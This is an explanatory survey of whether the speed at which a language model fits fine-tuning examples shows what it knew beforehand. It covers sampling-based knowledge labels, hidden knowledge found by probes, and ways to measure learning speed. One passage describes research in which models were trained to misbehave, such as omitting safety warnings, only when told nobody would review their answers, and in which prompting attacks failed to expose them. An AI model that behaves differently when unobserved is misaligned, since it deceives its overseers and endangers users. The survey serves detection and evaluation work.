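# Fitting speed in fine-tuning as a test of what a language model already knew

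## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models get most of their factual knowledge from training on an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train them further on a much smaller set of examples, a step called fine-tuning. When a fine-tuned model answers a question correctly, it is often hard to tell which stage the answer came from. Speed is one possible clue, because models get some examples right after very little fine-tuning and others only after a great deal. The question is whether that speed can show, for a single example, that the model already knew the answer before fine-tuning.

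Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model, before any fine-tuning. They used EntityQuestions, a public dataset of simple factual questions. The model's top answer to "Who founded Science of Mind?" was always Ernest Holmes, which is right. It answered "Where is Benedict located?" with Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never with Hubbard County, the answer in the dataset.

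Suppose someone adds the right answers, puts both questions in a fine-tuning set and trains for long enough. Gekhman and colleagues made 50 passes through their training data, and by then the model answered every training question correctly. A model trained like this will name both Ernest Holmes and Hubbard County. Its perfect final score on the training questions therefore can't be used to tell which answer it knew before fine-tuning, but it may have started giving one answer sooner than the other.

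### Training a model and asking it questions

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show in *Speech and Language Processing* how this can produce answers to questions. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin" once "Charles" has been added to the text.

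The standard measure of error in training is cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is close to zero when p is near 1 and rises steeply as p approaches 0. With natural logarithms, p = 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.105, and p = 0.001 gives about 6.9. For an answer of several tokens, the loss is usually averaged over the tokens. If a model gave "Hubbard" a probability of 0.001 and then, with "Hubbard" in place, gave "County" 0.9, the average loss would be about 3.5, and the easy second token would make the fact look half as difficult.

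After computing the loss, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of each update. One pass through the fine-tuning set is an epoch. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 6,142 examples in batches of 128, so an epoch was about 48 updates, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Another team might make one update per example at a rate twenty times higher. "Learned by the third epoch" would then mean something different, so speeds can be safely compared only within one training run.

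Fine-tuning works the same way as pretraining but on new data, here questions paired with target answers. In full fine-tuning, which Gekhman and colleagues used, every parameter may change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small add-on, the adapter. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA can learn two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the model uses W + BA, up to a scaling factor, in place of W. B and A together have about 131,000 entries, under 1 percent of the nearly 17 million in W. The number 16 is the adapter's rank, which limits how complicated a change the training can make.

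Greedy decoding gets an answer from a model by taking the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. Sampled decoding draws each token at random according to its probability. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be drawn. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the probability of the most likely word rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1.

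What a model appears to know can depend heavily on how its answers are generated. If the right answer has a probability of 0.02, greedy decoding will almost certainly miss it, but fifty random samples have about a 64 percent chance of including it at least once. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) use this contrast in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*. They say a model has latent knowledge of a fact if at least one of fifty samples drawn at temperature 1 is correct. Here the term covers facts that appear in some samples but are not the model's top answer.

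### Elicitation, new learning and memorization

Elicitation is improvement that comes from making existing knowledge or skill easier to express, whereas new learning is improvement that requires information the pretrained model did not hold. Fine-tuning on the Science of Mind question could only elicit knowledge, since the model already answered Ernest Holmes. If the samples are a fair guide, fine-tuning on the Benedict question had to supply information the model lacked.

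Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make much the same distinction for skills and behaviours. They describe elicitation as raising the probability of what the model could already produce in practice, and creation as extending what it can produce. They stress that a performance gain alone does not show which occurred.

The definition needs the words "in practice" because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every string of tokens, so it could in principle produce any answer. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in fifty samples and a 99 percent chance of appearing in five thousand. Someone who drew enough samples would call that answer known, but they might be wrong, because a model that merely guesses at American counties will sometimes name Hubbard County.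 The labels therefore need a stated procedure. An example counts as Known if the pretrained model sometimes produces the answer under that procedure, and as Unknown if it never does.

A model that never states a fact when sampled may still know it. Hidden knowledge is knowledge that sampling rarely or never brings out, but that may show in the model's internal states or in the score it gives to a correct statement. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, produced something like it by teaching a model twenty invented facts in sequence. As the model learned later facts, it stopped answering questions about earlier ones correctly. Across 54 cases in which the model failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, it kept a median of 69 percent of the boost that training had given to the probability of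 a sentence stating the fact. These facts were taught in fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may not linger in the same way.

Memorization is the third term, and it is narrower than it sounds. A model has memorized a training example when it can reproduce the target answer but cannot use it beyond that example or its close variants. (Usage varies. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi apply the word to any improvement on facts in the training set.)

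A model can memorize a new fact without being able to reason from it. O'Neill and colleagues invented a metal, Zorvathine, that melts when cooled below −10 °C. No pretrained model could know this, so whatever a model later says about Zorvathine comes from the fine-tuning. If asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model that has absorbed the fact will answer that the vessel would melt, while one that has only memorized it may just recite the melting point. The researchers graded answers both strictly, for the right conclusion, and leniently, giving credit for stating the fact. After training on the same sentence repeatedly in two formats, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher on the lenient grading. After training on 24 varied examples of each fact, the difference was only 3 to 4 points. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also notes a plainer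 failure from earlier work, that fine-tuning on "A is B" does not teach a model "B is A".

A model can also memorize an answer that contradicts a fact it already has, without losing that fact. Gekhman and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's place of birth. Suppose the model knows that he was born in Honolulu, but the fine-tuning set gives London. With enough training the model will answer London, but it may still retain the original fact and may not treat London as his birthplace in any other context. They offered this as a reason not to use made-up facts in their experiments, since a false answer about a familiar person updates old knowledge and is a poor stand-in for new knowledge.

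Some evidence suggests that such overlays are thin. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a model on altered facts while limiting damage to its unrelated knowledge. The model almost always gave the new answer when the question was worded as in training, but much less often when it was rephrased. This model generates text differently from the ones discussed so far, so the result applies to them only by analogy. An older study of small, controlled models, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), also supports this. It found that fine-tuning changed the pretrained abilities very little and that further training could revive ones that seemed lost.

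The Obama case is hard to sort into one of two categories because the model knows a lot about the subject of the question, including the true answer, but the target answer is new to it. An example counts as Known only if the model already knew that particular target, even if it knew the topic well.

### Why it matters where an answer came from

One reason to ask this question is that people may need to train a model that is more capable than the people or programs marking its work. Suppose a strong model learns from labels written by a weaker model, or by a person who could not check everything, and some of the labels are wrong. If the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, we might hope that the labels only pointed it towards a task it already knew how to do. But a student can also fit its supervisor's mistakes one by one until it reproduces them. Researchers study this situation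 in weak-to-strong experiments. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) considers the related problem that a model may have internal features that track the truth while its outputs match what a judge with limited evidence would conclude.

The other reason is risk. Governments and developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and a model can fail such a test either because it lacks the ability or because nobody has brought it out. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have drawn latent abilities from models, sometimes long after release. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone with few resources may be able to unlock a latent ability with little data and computing power, but would have to supply the information for a missing one themselves,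 which is a higher barrier.

Eliciting a latent capability can take very little training. An earlier paper from the same group, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that a single training example is sometimes enough. An evaluator who sees a model do badly on a dangerous task would want to know whether training it on one example would make it do well.

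### The candidate test

A model has fitted a training example once it gives the target answer to the training question. The example's fitting speed is how early in training this happens or, by another measure, how fast its loss falls. Under the candidate test, if the model fits an example early compared with the others in the same run, training drew the answer out of knowledge the model already had, and if it fits the example late, training added the answer.

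The idea calls for caution because Donoway and colleagues argue that the usual measures of fine-tuning, including loss curves, do not cleanly separate elicitation from teaching. Both can start from the same score and produce steady improvement. Their alternative estimates how much generalizable information a model absorbs from a whole dataset. The fitting-speed test is more ambitious in one respect, since it is meant to show whether the model already knew each individual example. It must meet three requirements before its results can be trusted.

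The test first requires that fitting speed track prior knowledge. On average it does. Gekhman and colleagues found that Unknown examples took substantially longer to fit, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order in other models. But two groups can differ clearly in their typical speed and still overlap so much that the speed of one example is weak evidence of whether the model already knew it.

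Fitting speed must also correlate less strongly with other things than with prior knowledge. A model might fit answers early because they are short, common, or easy to guess from the form of the question, even if it didn't already know them. For example, "Which country is it in?" has a couple of hundred possible answers, while "Who is she married to?" has millions. If features like these explain most of the variation in speed, an early fit is better evidence about the question than about what the model already knew.

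Finally, the test must reveal more than one could learn by asking the model before training. Asking is direct but can be expensive. Gekhman and colleagues collected 170 answers per question, more than 15 million in all, while anyone already fine-tuning a model can record fitting speeds along the way. But if speed only reproduces what those answers showed, with extra noise, at best it saves money. It would be far more valuable if it revealed knowledge that sampling misses.

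A similar test has worked for behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the responses. One, for instance, then failed to warn users of obvious dangers. Each model had a well-behaved control, and ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the misbehaving models from the controls. The researchers then fine-tuned all ten models on blatant examples of the bad behaviour, changing only 5 percent of the parameters. Every misbehaving model picked up its own behaviour faster than its control did. The difference shrank when the researchers trained too many parameters, and the models learned nothing when they trained too few.

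This is encouraging, but it falls short of the test proposed here. Kane and colleagues have not established how often their method raises a false alarm or misses a real case. More importantly, they chose behaviours that any competent model is already capable of, such as leaving out a warning, so speed revealed a tendency rather than knowledge of a fact. To name Hubbard County, a model must have got the information from somewhere or made a lucky guess.

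## Deciding what the model knew before training

To test whether fitting speed reveals prior knowledge, researchers must first determine by some other means which answers the model knew before fine-tuning. A language model contains no list of facts to look up, and developers rarely publish all the text it learned from. So researchers question the model before fine-tuning and label each example according to its answers. If a label is wrong, they may count a correct result from the speed test as an error, or miss a real error.

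### Labelling by repeated questioning

Gekhman and colleagues call their procedure SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. Their version of PaLM 2-S had not been trained to follow instructions, so they showed it the answer format with a 4-shot prompt, which puts four solved examples before each question. Before "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" the prompt gave four other people and their occupations, but nothing about Konopka.

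The choice of solved examples in the prompt can change the model's answer, so the researchers drew ten random sets of examples for each type of question. With each of the ten resulting prompts, they took one greedy answer and sixteen answers sampled at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted an answer as correct only if its text matched the answer in the dataset (exact match).

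P_Correct is the fraction of answers that are correct. Gekhman and colleagues compute it separately for the 10 greedy answers (T = 0) and the 160 sampled ones (T > 0), then use the two values to put each example in one of four categories.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 1 | any value |
| MaybeKnown | 0 < P_Correct(T = 0) < 1 | any value |
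| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 0 | P_Correct(T > 0) > 0 |
| Unknown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 0 | P_Correct(T > 0) = 0 |

HighlyKnown, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown together make up the Known group.

In an invented example, the question is "Where was Ada Morwell born?" and the target answer is Leeds. The model's ten greedy answers are London seven times and Manchester three times. Its 160 sampled answers are London 88 times, Manchester 41 times, Leeds 12 times and other towns 19 times. P_Correct is 0 for the greedy answers and 12/160 = 0.075 for the samples, so the example is WeaklyKnown. One greedy "Leeds" would have made it MaybeKnown, and ten would have made it HighlyKnown. If the model had written "Leeds, England" all twelve times, all twelve would have failed exact match and the example would be Unknown.

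In the full set of 81,700 training questions, 24 percent were HighlyKnown, 25 percent MaybeKnown, 17 percent WeaklyKnown and 34 percent Unknown. Only 5 percent of the questions asking which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53 percent of those asking where someone was born. The model may well know more about countries, but countries are also easier to guess. If it named the right country 2 percent of the time just because that country is a common answer, there would be a 96 percent chance of at least one correct answer in 160 independent samples, which is enough for the question to count as Known. A Known label is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge when there are few plausible answers.

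### How good the labels are

Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed to match the dataset. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were either more or less specific than it. The check tested single answers rather than the Unknown label, which a question gets only when all 170 of its answers fail to match.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a later study with the same lead author, suggests that exact match can miss many correct answers. It used another language model to judge whether answers meant the same thing as the dataset's. On four types of question, exact match recognized only 19 to 40 percent of the correct answers. This is compatible with the earlier 90 percent because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about sixty to one, so most answers that fail to match can still be wrong even if exact match misses most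 of the right ones. The models in the later study also saw no solved examples, so their wording probably varied more.

Exact match wrongly labels a question Unknown when it rejects every correct answer the model gave. In *Inside-Out*, 64 percent of questions had no answer in the dataset's own wording among a thousand samples, but only 56 percent had no correct answer in any wording. The model had therefore given a correct answer to about one in eight of the questions that exact match would have labeled Unknown.

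In the 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on Unknown questions that the models had not trained on, so a correct answer had to come from earlier knowledge or a guess. Across all the training sets and stopping points they compared, the models answered at most 3.2 percent of these questions correctly. The researchers concluded that SliCK mislabels at most about 3 percent of Unknown examples.

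This conclusion assumes that fine-tuning would have brought out the knowledge if the model had it, and the paper's own results give reason to doubt that. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown test questions never rose above 17.2 percent, although the original model had answered each of them correctly at least once. A model can evidently hold some trace of a fact and still get the question wrong after fine-tuning. The 3.2 percent figure is good evidence that few Unknown facts are easy to bring out, but it sets no upper limit on how many the model holds in a less accessible form.

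Another method, which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, is to give the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True". Gekhman and colleagues computed it for the dataset's answers and treated examples below a cut-off as Unknown. When they set the cut-off so that P(True) and SliCK labelled the same share of examples Unknown, fine-tuned models correctly answered many more of the examples in P(True)'s Unknown group than in SliCK's. They describe the comparison as preliminary. It also somewhat favours SliCK, because it tests whether the model later produces the answer, and SliCK is based on producing answers while P(True) is based on recognising them.

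Using fewer than ten prompts made the labels worse by the same measure. A simple calculation shows why varying the prompts helps. Suppose that one prompt in ten contains solved examples that lead the model to give the right answer 10 percent of the time, and that the other nine never do. Researchers would miss the answer 90 percent of the time if they drew all 160 samples with one random prompt, but 43 percent of the time if they drew sixteen with each of ten random prompts.

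### A cheaper probe, and what zero means

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi test for latent knowledge with fifty samples drawn at temperature 1, compared with SliCK's 170 answers. They call the knowledge high if at least 10 percent of the samples are correct, and moderate if some are correct but fewer than that. Their facts link medical and biological terms to code numbers. For example, ataxia (poor coordination) is HP:0001251 in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of signs of disease. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Of 378 terms that the model got wrong under greedy decoding, taken from a similar list for genes, 40 showed latent knowledge.

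Code numbers suit this method because they are hard to guess. The phenotype list has 18,961 entries, so fifty random guesses at valid codes would include the right one about 0.3 percent of the time. One correct sample is therefore much better evidence that the model already knew the answer than it would be for a question about countries.

The fifty samples may even find answers that SliCK's 160 miss, because they are drawn at temperature 1 rather than 0.5. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each token's probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a wrong one-word answer has a probability of 50 percent and ten others, including the right one, have 5 percent each, the right answer falls to about 0.9 percent at temperature 0.5. Fifty samples at temperature 1 would then miss it 8 percent of the time, while 160 samples at temperature 0.5 would miss it 23 percent of the time.

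Neither method can show that the probability of a right answer is zero. If each sample has a chance p of being correct, n independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 percent, fifty samples are all wrong about 60 percent of the time, and 170 samples about 18 percent. The largest p that would still make every sample wrong at least 5 percent of the time is 5.8 percent for fifty samples, 1.7 percent for 170, and 0.3 percent for a thousand. These figures are only rough for SliCK, because its answers share ten prompts and ten of the answers are greedy.

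Some of what looks like new learning in an Unknown group may be knowledge the model already had but the samples missed. Taking more samples can reduce this problem, but it also lets more lucky guesses into the Known group.

### Facts that sampling does not show

Hidden knowledge is a more serious problem, because no practical number of samples would reveal it. *Inside-Out* defines it using methods that score correct and incorrect answers to a question with information from the model. For each question, the degree of knowledge, K, is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

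For the internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. They trained it on 2,000 separate questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with a wrong answer from the same model. The output-based scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

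One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" This B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. The list had two correct and four incorrect answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Generation probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five and the probe ranked all eight. In a thousand samples the model produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses", the dataset's answer, so exact match would have classified this example as Unknown.

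The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, whose answers are hard to guess. On average, K was 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best output-based score, with a difference of 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. For 56 percent of questions, a thousand samples contained no correct answer, so the researchers added one by hand. The probe ranked that added answer above every wrong one in 9 percent of all questions, or 7.2 percent when the researchers counted only answers to which the model gave a probability below 1 percent. Dividing 7.2 by 56 suggests that the models knew the answer to about 13 percent of the questions for which a thousand samples contained no correct answer.

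Luck probably explains little of this, at least for the questions about spouses. These had more than 200 candidate answers each on average, so a probe with no information would seldom rank the right one first. The researchers also removed overlapping facts from the probe's training questions, so it could not have learned the test answers there. Still, it is debatable whether a model "knows" something that only a trained classifier can extract.

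*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines how much of the apparent gap requires access to a model's internals. In one case, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered yes to every question, so its accuracy was no better than chance. Yet it assigned yes a higher probability when yes was the right answer than when it was not, so changing the cut-off for a yes would have recovered the information without a probe. This is a good reason to compare probes with the best available reading of the output, but it does not explain why a model fails to name a person's spouse in a thousand attempts.

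Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for inaccessible facts without using internal states. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave models the article's text up to the answer. The model either continued the text or answered a question placed after it. If more than half of eight responses to either task were correct, the fact counted as encoded. To count as known, it also had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the article, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

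GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, frontier models when the study was done, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without step-by-step thinking. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least-visited pages but directly recalled only 63.3 percent of those it encoded, compared with 84.6 percent for the most-visited pages. In models built for thinking, turning it on recovered 40 to 65 percent of facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only 5 to 20 percent of facts that were not encoded. This supports the idea that the context revealed stored facts and did not just make guessing easier.

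The "quarter to a third" figure does not apply to SliCK's Unknown group. A model that gives the right answer in three of eight tries does not know the fact by Calderon and colleagues' standard, but SliCK would classify the example as Known. The share of facts that a model fails to encode also depends on its size. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, it was 85 percent for the model with 1 billion parameters and 23 percent for the one with 27 billion. An Unknown label will therefore usually mean that the fact is missing from a very small model, but this is a much less safe assumption for a large one.

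### What hidden facts do to the Unknown group

Suppose an Unknown group of 1,000 examples includes 130 hidden facts, in line with the 13 percent from *Inside-Out*, and the speed test flags 150 of the 1,000 as already known because the model fits them early. According to the labels, all 150 are false alarms, a rate of 15 percent. But if the 150 include all 130 hidden facts, which the model knew but sampling missed, then the test wrongly flagged only 20 of the 870 new facts, or 2.3 percent.

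Hidden facts might equally be slow to fit, since the model has difficulty producing them. In that case, all 150 early fits would be false alarms, a rate of 17 percent, and the test would have missed every hidden fact. Fitting speed alone can't show which of these happened, because using it that way would assume the test works. A probe run before training could help. If it ranked the right answer first much more often for Unknown examples fitted early than for those fitted late, some of the apparent false alarms would be facts the model already knew.

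Kaplan and colleagues dealt with doubtful labels by dropping the middle categories. They questioned the model twenty times about each fact, with three random solved examples each time, and kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. The two groups are clearly different, but twenty tries would still miss an answer that the model gives 1 percent of the time in about 82 percent of cases. Dropping the middle categories also makes the speed test look better than it would in ordinary use. Those categories made up 42 percent of Gekhman and colleagues' training questions, and they contain most of the cases where a user would be unsure.

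### Real or invented facts

Researchers could avoid hidden knowledge by inventing the Unknown facts. One way is to give a real subject a false answer, but the model often already knows the true one, as in the earlier example of Barack Obama and London. It may then fit the false answer slowly because the two answers conflict, rather than because it lacks the fact.

The other way is to invent the subject too. Kaplan and colleagues combined parts of real place names to make new ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and assigned each to a real country, so no pretrained model could already know the answer. They also made a set with random identifiers in place of names. Gekhman and colleagues object that such facts represent only a small part of what is new to a model in practice, because usually the subject is familiar and only the answer is missing. The form of an invented name may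 also make training change the model differently than a real name would.

Real events from after a model's training ended are a useful compromise. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training text. They wrote questions about passages in that text and, for comparison, about events after 25 March 2025. Since some later events are predictable, they removed any question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly at least once in eleven tries. They acknowledge that this leaves an unusually hard set of questions.

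The published text is less helpful for choosing the Known group, because a model may not have retained a fact it was trained on. For rare facts that were in the training text, Ye and colleagues report that a probe scored 84 percent while the models' own answers scored 54 percent. Finding an example in the text is evidence that the model could know it, but researchers still have to question the model to find out whether it does.

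Researchers could also add a control within the real Unknown facts by swapping answers between some of the questions and fine-tuning the model on the true and swapped pairs together. If the model fitted the true pairs faster on average, the type of question and the set of possible answers could not explain the difference. The pretrained model must then have had some information linking those subjects to their true answers, even though sampling had not revealed it.

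## Recording the speed of each example and setting a cut-off

After labelling the examples, researchers can fine-tune the model and track its progress on each one. They must then reduce each example's record to a single speed and decide how fast counts as evidence of earlier knowledge. Either choice can change how an example is classified.

### Five measures of speed

During training, a program can check whether the model's greedy answer is correct and measure the loss on the target answer. The table below gives invented losses for three examples with one-token answers. Epoch 0 is the model before fine-tuning, and a tick marks a correct greedy answer.

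| Example | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 ✓ | 0.5 ✓ | 0.4 ✓ | 0.4 ✓ |
| B | 2.2 | 0.6 ✓ | 1.6 | 0.6 ✓ | 1.2 | 0.5 ✓ | 0.3 ✓ |
| C | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 ✓ | 0.1 ✓ | 0.1 ✓ |

Write L(t) for the loss after epoch t. Five common measures put the examples in four different orders:

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C | Fastest to slowest |
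|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | smallest t with a correct answer | 3 | 1 | 4 | B, A, C |
| Lasting correct answer | smallest t with correct answers from then on | 3 | 5 | 4 | A, C, B |
| Loss after two epochs | L(2) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | A, C, B |
| Fall in loss per epoch | (L(0) − L(2)) / 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.75 | C, B, A |
| Area under the loss curve | (L(1) + … + L(6)) / 6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.13 | A, B, C |

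Researchers can also measure fitting speed per update. If L(k) is an example's loss after k updates, its average fall per update is (L(0) − L(k)) / k. The table uses k = 96, which is two epochs of 48 updates each.

The first correct answer is the natural measure for finding knowledge that needs only a little training to bring out, but it also counts lucky guesses. B was right after epoch 1, wrong after epoch 2, and did not settle until epoch 5. Such reversals are common. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight copies of each model while training it to reason, then tested them on questions from outside the training set. For 6.4 to 56.1 percent of the questions, depending on the model, method and test, at least one copy was right but the last was wrong. The highest figures were on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question.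 Eight rounds of random guessing would get 90 percent of such questions right at least once.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this kind of luck in multiple-choice tests. Suppose accuracy is *a* before training and *b* afterwards, and the model guesses evenly among *m* options when it doesn't know the answer. The share of questions that go from wrong to right by luck is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*m* − 1). With four options and a rise from 40 to 70 percent, that is 6 percent of all questions. The correction applies only to the total and can't identify which right answers were lucky.

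Recording the epoch from which an answer stays correct filters out most lucky guesses. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) uses this measure under the name first-split learning time. However, one late mistake can move an example from the front of the ranking to the back, and the measure can't be calculated until training ends. The paper also describes a steadier alternative from earlier work, which counts the epochs with a correct answer. By that count, A and B would tie with four each.

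Loss after k updates suits short runs, because it needs no generated answers and can show progress before the top answer changes. However, a low loss may only mean that the loss started low. Before training, the model gave A's answer a probability of 0.30 and C's 0.0009, so much of A's lead after two epochs was already there at the start. To find out whether speed adds information beyond the model's original probabilities, researchers should compare examples with similar starting losses.

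Measuring the fall in loss removes the head start, but it overcorrects. A loss that starts at 1.2 can't fall by more than 1.2, so C ranks far ahead even though its answer was the least familiar to the model. Dividing by the total fall does not solve the problem. *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* (Mekala, Nguyen and Shang, 2024) defines a "learning percentage" as the drop in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) during one epoch divided by the total drop over training. For the first epoch, C scores 95 percent and A 47 percent. The measure worked well for choosing useful training examples, but as a test of earlier knowledge it would put A and C in the wrong order. The fall in loss is the right measure of how much training changed the model.

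The area under the loss curve uses every check, so one odd result matters less, and it can rank examples that the model never fits. But it mixes the starting loss with the speed of the fall, and in a long run the later epochs outweigh the early ones. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) used this measure on models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. With LoRA, examples that had divided human annotators tended to end with a higher loss than they started with, so a record of speed needs to allow for losses that rise.

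### Earlier work on single examples

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues tracked how image classifiers learned and forgot individual training examples. A learning event occurs when the network's answer changes from wrong to right between two checks, and a forgetting event occurs when it changes from right to wrong. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 31 percent of the training examples were unforgettable in all five runs, compared with 92 percent of the handwritten digits in MNIST. The time of the first learning event was only moderately correlated with the number of forgetting events (rank correlation 0.56), so an early success is limited evidence that the answer will last.

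Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used probabilities as well as right and wrong answers. If p(e) is the probability of the correct label after epoch e, out of E epochs, their main measures are:

- confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ p(e)
- variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p(e) − μ)²]
- correctness: the share of epochs in which the model's answer is right

Plotting confidence against variability gives a map of the dataset. Examples with high confidence and low variability are called "easy to learn", those with low confidence and low variability "hard to learn", and those with high variability "ambiguous". Many of the hard-to-learn examples had wrong labels.

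These names can mislead when the examples are facts. In the invented table, C has a variability of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for B and 0.10 for A. C would count as the most ambiguous even though its probability never fell, because steady learning can produce high variability, just as wavering can.

Researchers still use both approaches. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) adapts cartography to data about which of two responses people prefer. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares use the three cartography measures in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) to compare training examples written by language models with ones written by people. Steele found that confidence and area under the loss curve ranked examples almost identically, with a correlation of about −0.99. For facts, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi record the epoch in which the model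 first answers correctly, while Gekhman and colleagues plot the share of Known and Unknown examples that the model has fitted after each epoch.

### When to check and which tokens to score

Toneva and colleagues checked each example only when it came up in training, because testing every example after every update would have taken too much computation. The training program computes the loss at that point anyway, so recording it adds almost no work. This method misses any changes between checks, so the true number of forgetting events may be higher than the count.

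The first value recorded this way is the first-pass loss, the loss on an example just before the model first trains on it. These losses are not quite comparable, because those in the first batch are measured on the original model, while those in the last batch of the epoch are measured on a model that has already learned the answer format from thousands of other examples. Checking all the examples together at the end of each epoch is fairer. The model will still have trained on some examples more recently than others, but shuffling the order each epoch evens this out over time.

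End-of-epoch checks may be too infrequent to distinguish the easiest facts by speed. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model took about one epoch on average to fit facts with high latent knowledge, so many of them would get the same recorded speed. Extra checks after, say, 6, 12 and 24 updates could separate them, provided the researchers note which examples the model has already trained on.

The amount of computation needed to check how fast each example is learned depends on the measure. For Gekhman and colleagues' 6,142 training questions, generating one greedy answer per question after each of 50 epochs requires about 307,000 answers. Labelling the same questions with 170 answers each requires about 1.04 million, or 3.4 times as many. Stopping the checks after ten epochs, or recording only losses, would save far more computation.

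The loss should cover only the answer tokens. Suppose a question has eight tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and its answer has two with an average loss of 3.5, so the average over all ten is 2.3. After one epoch, the model has learned the common wording "Where is … located?", which lowers the question's average to 1.0, but the answer is no more likely than before. The overall average has fallen by about a third, to 1.5, although the model has learned nothing about the fact.

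*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) measures an example's difficulty by the model's perplexity on the response only, and compares this with its perplexity on the same response without the instruction. For facts, this comparison would help show whether "London" has a low loss because of the question or because it is a common answer.

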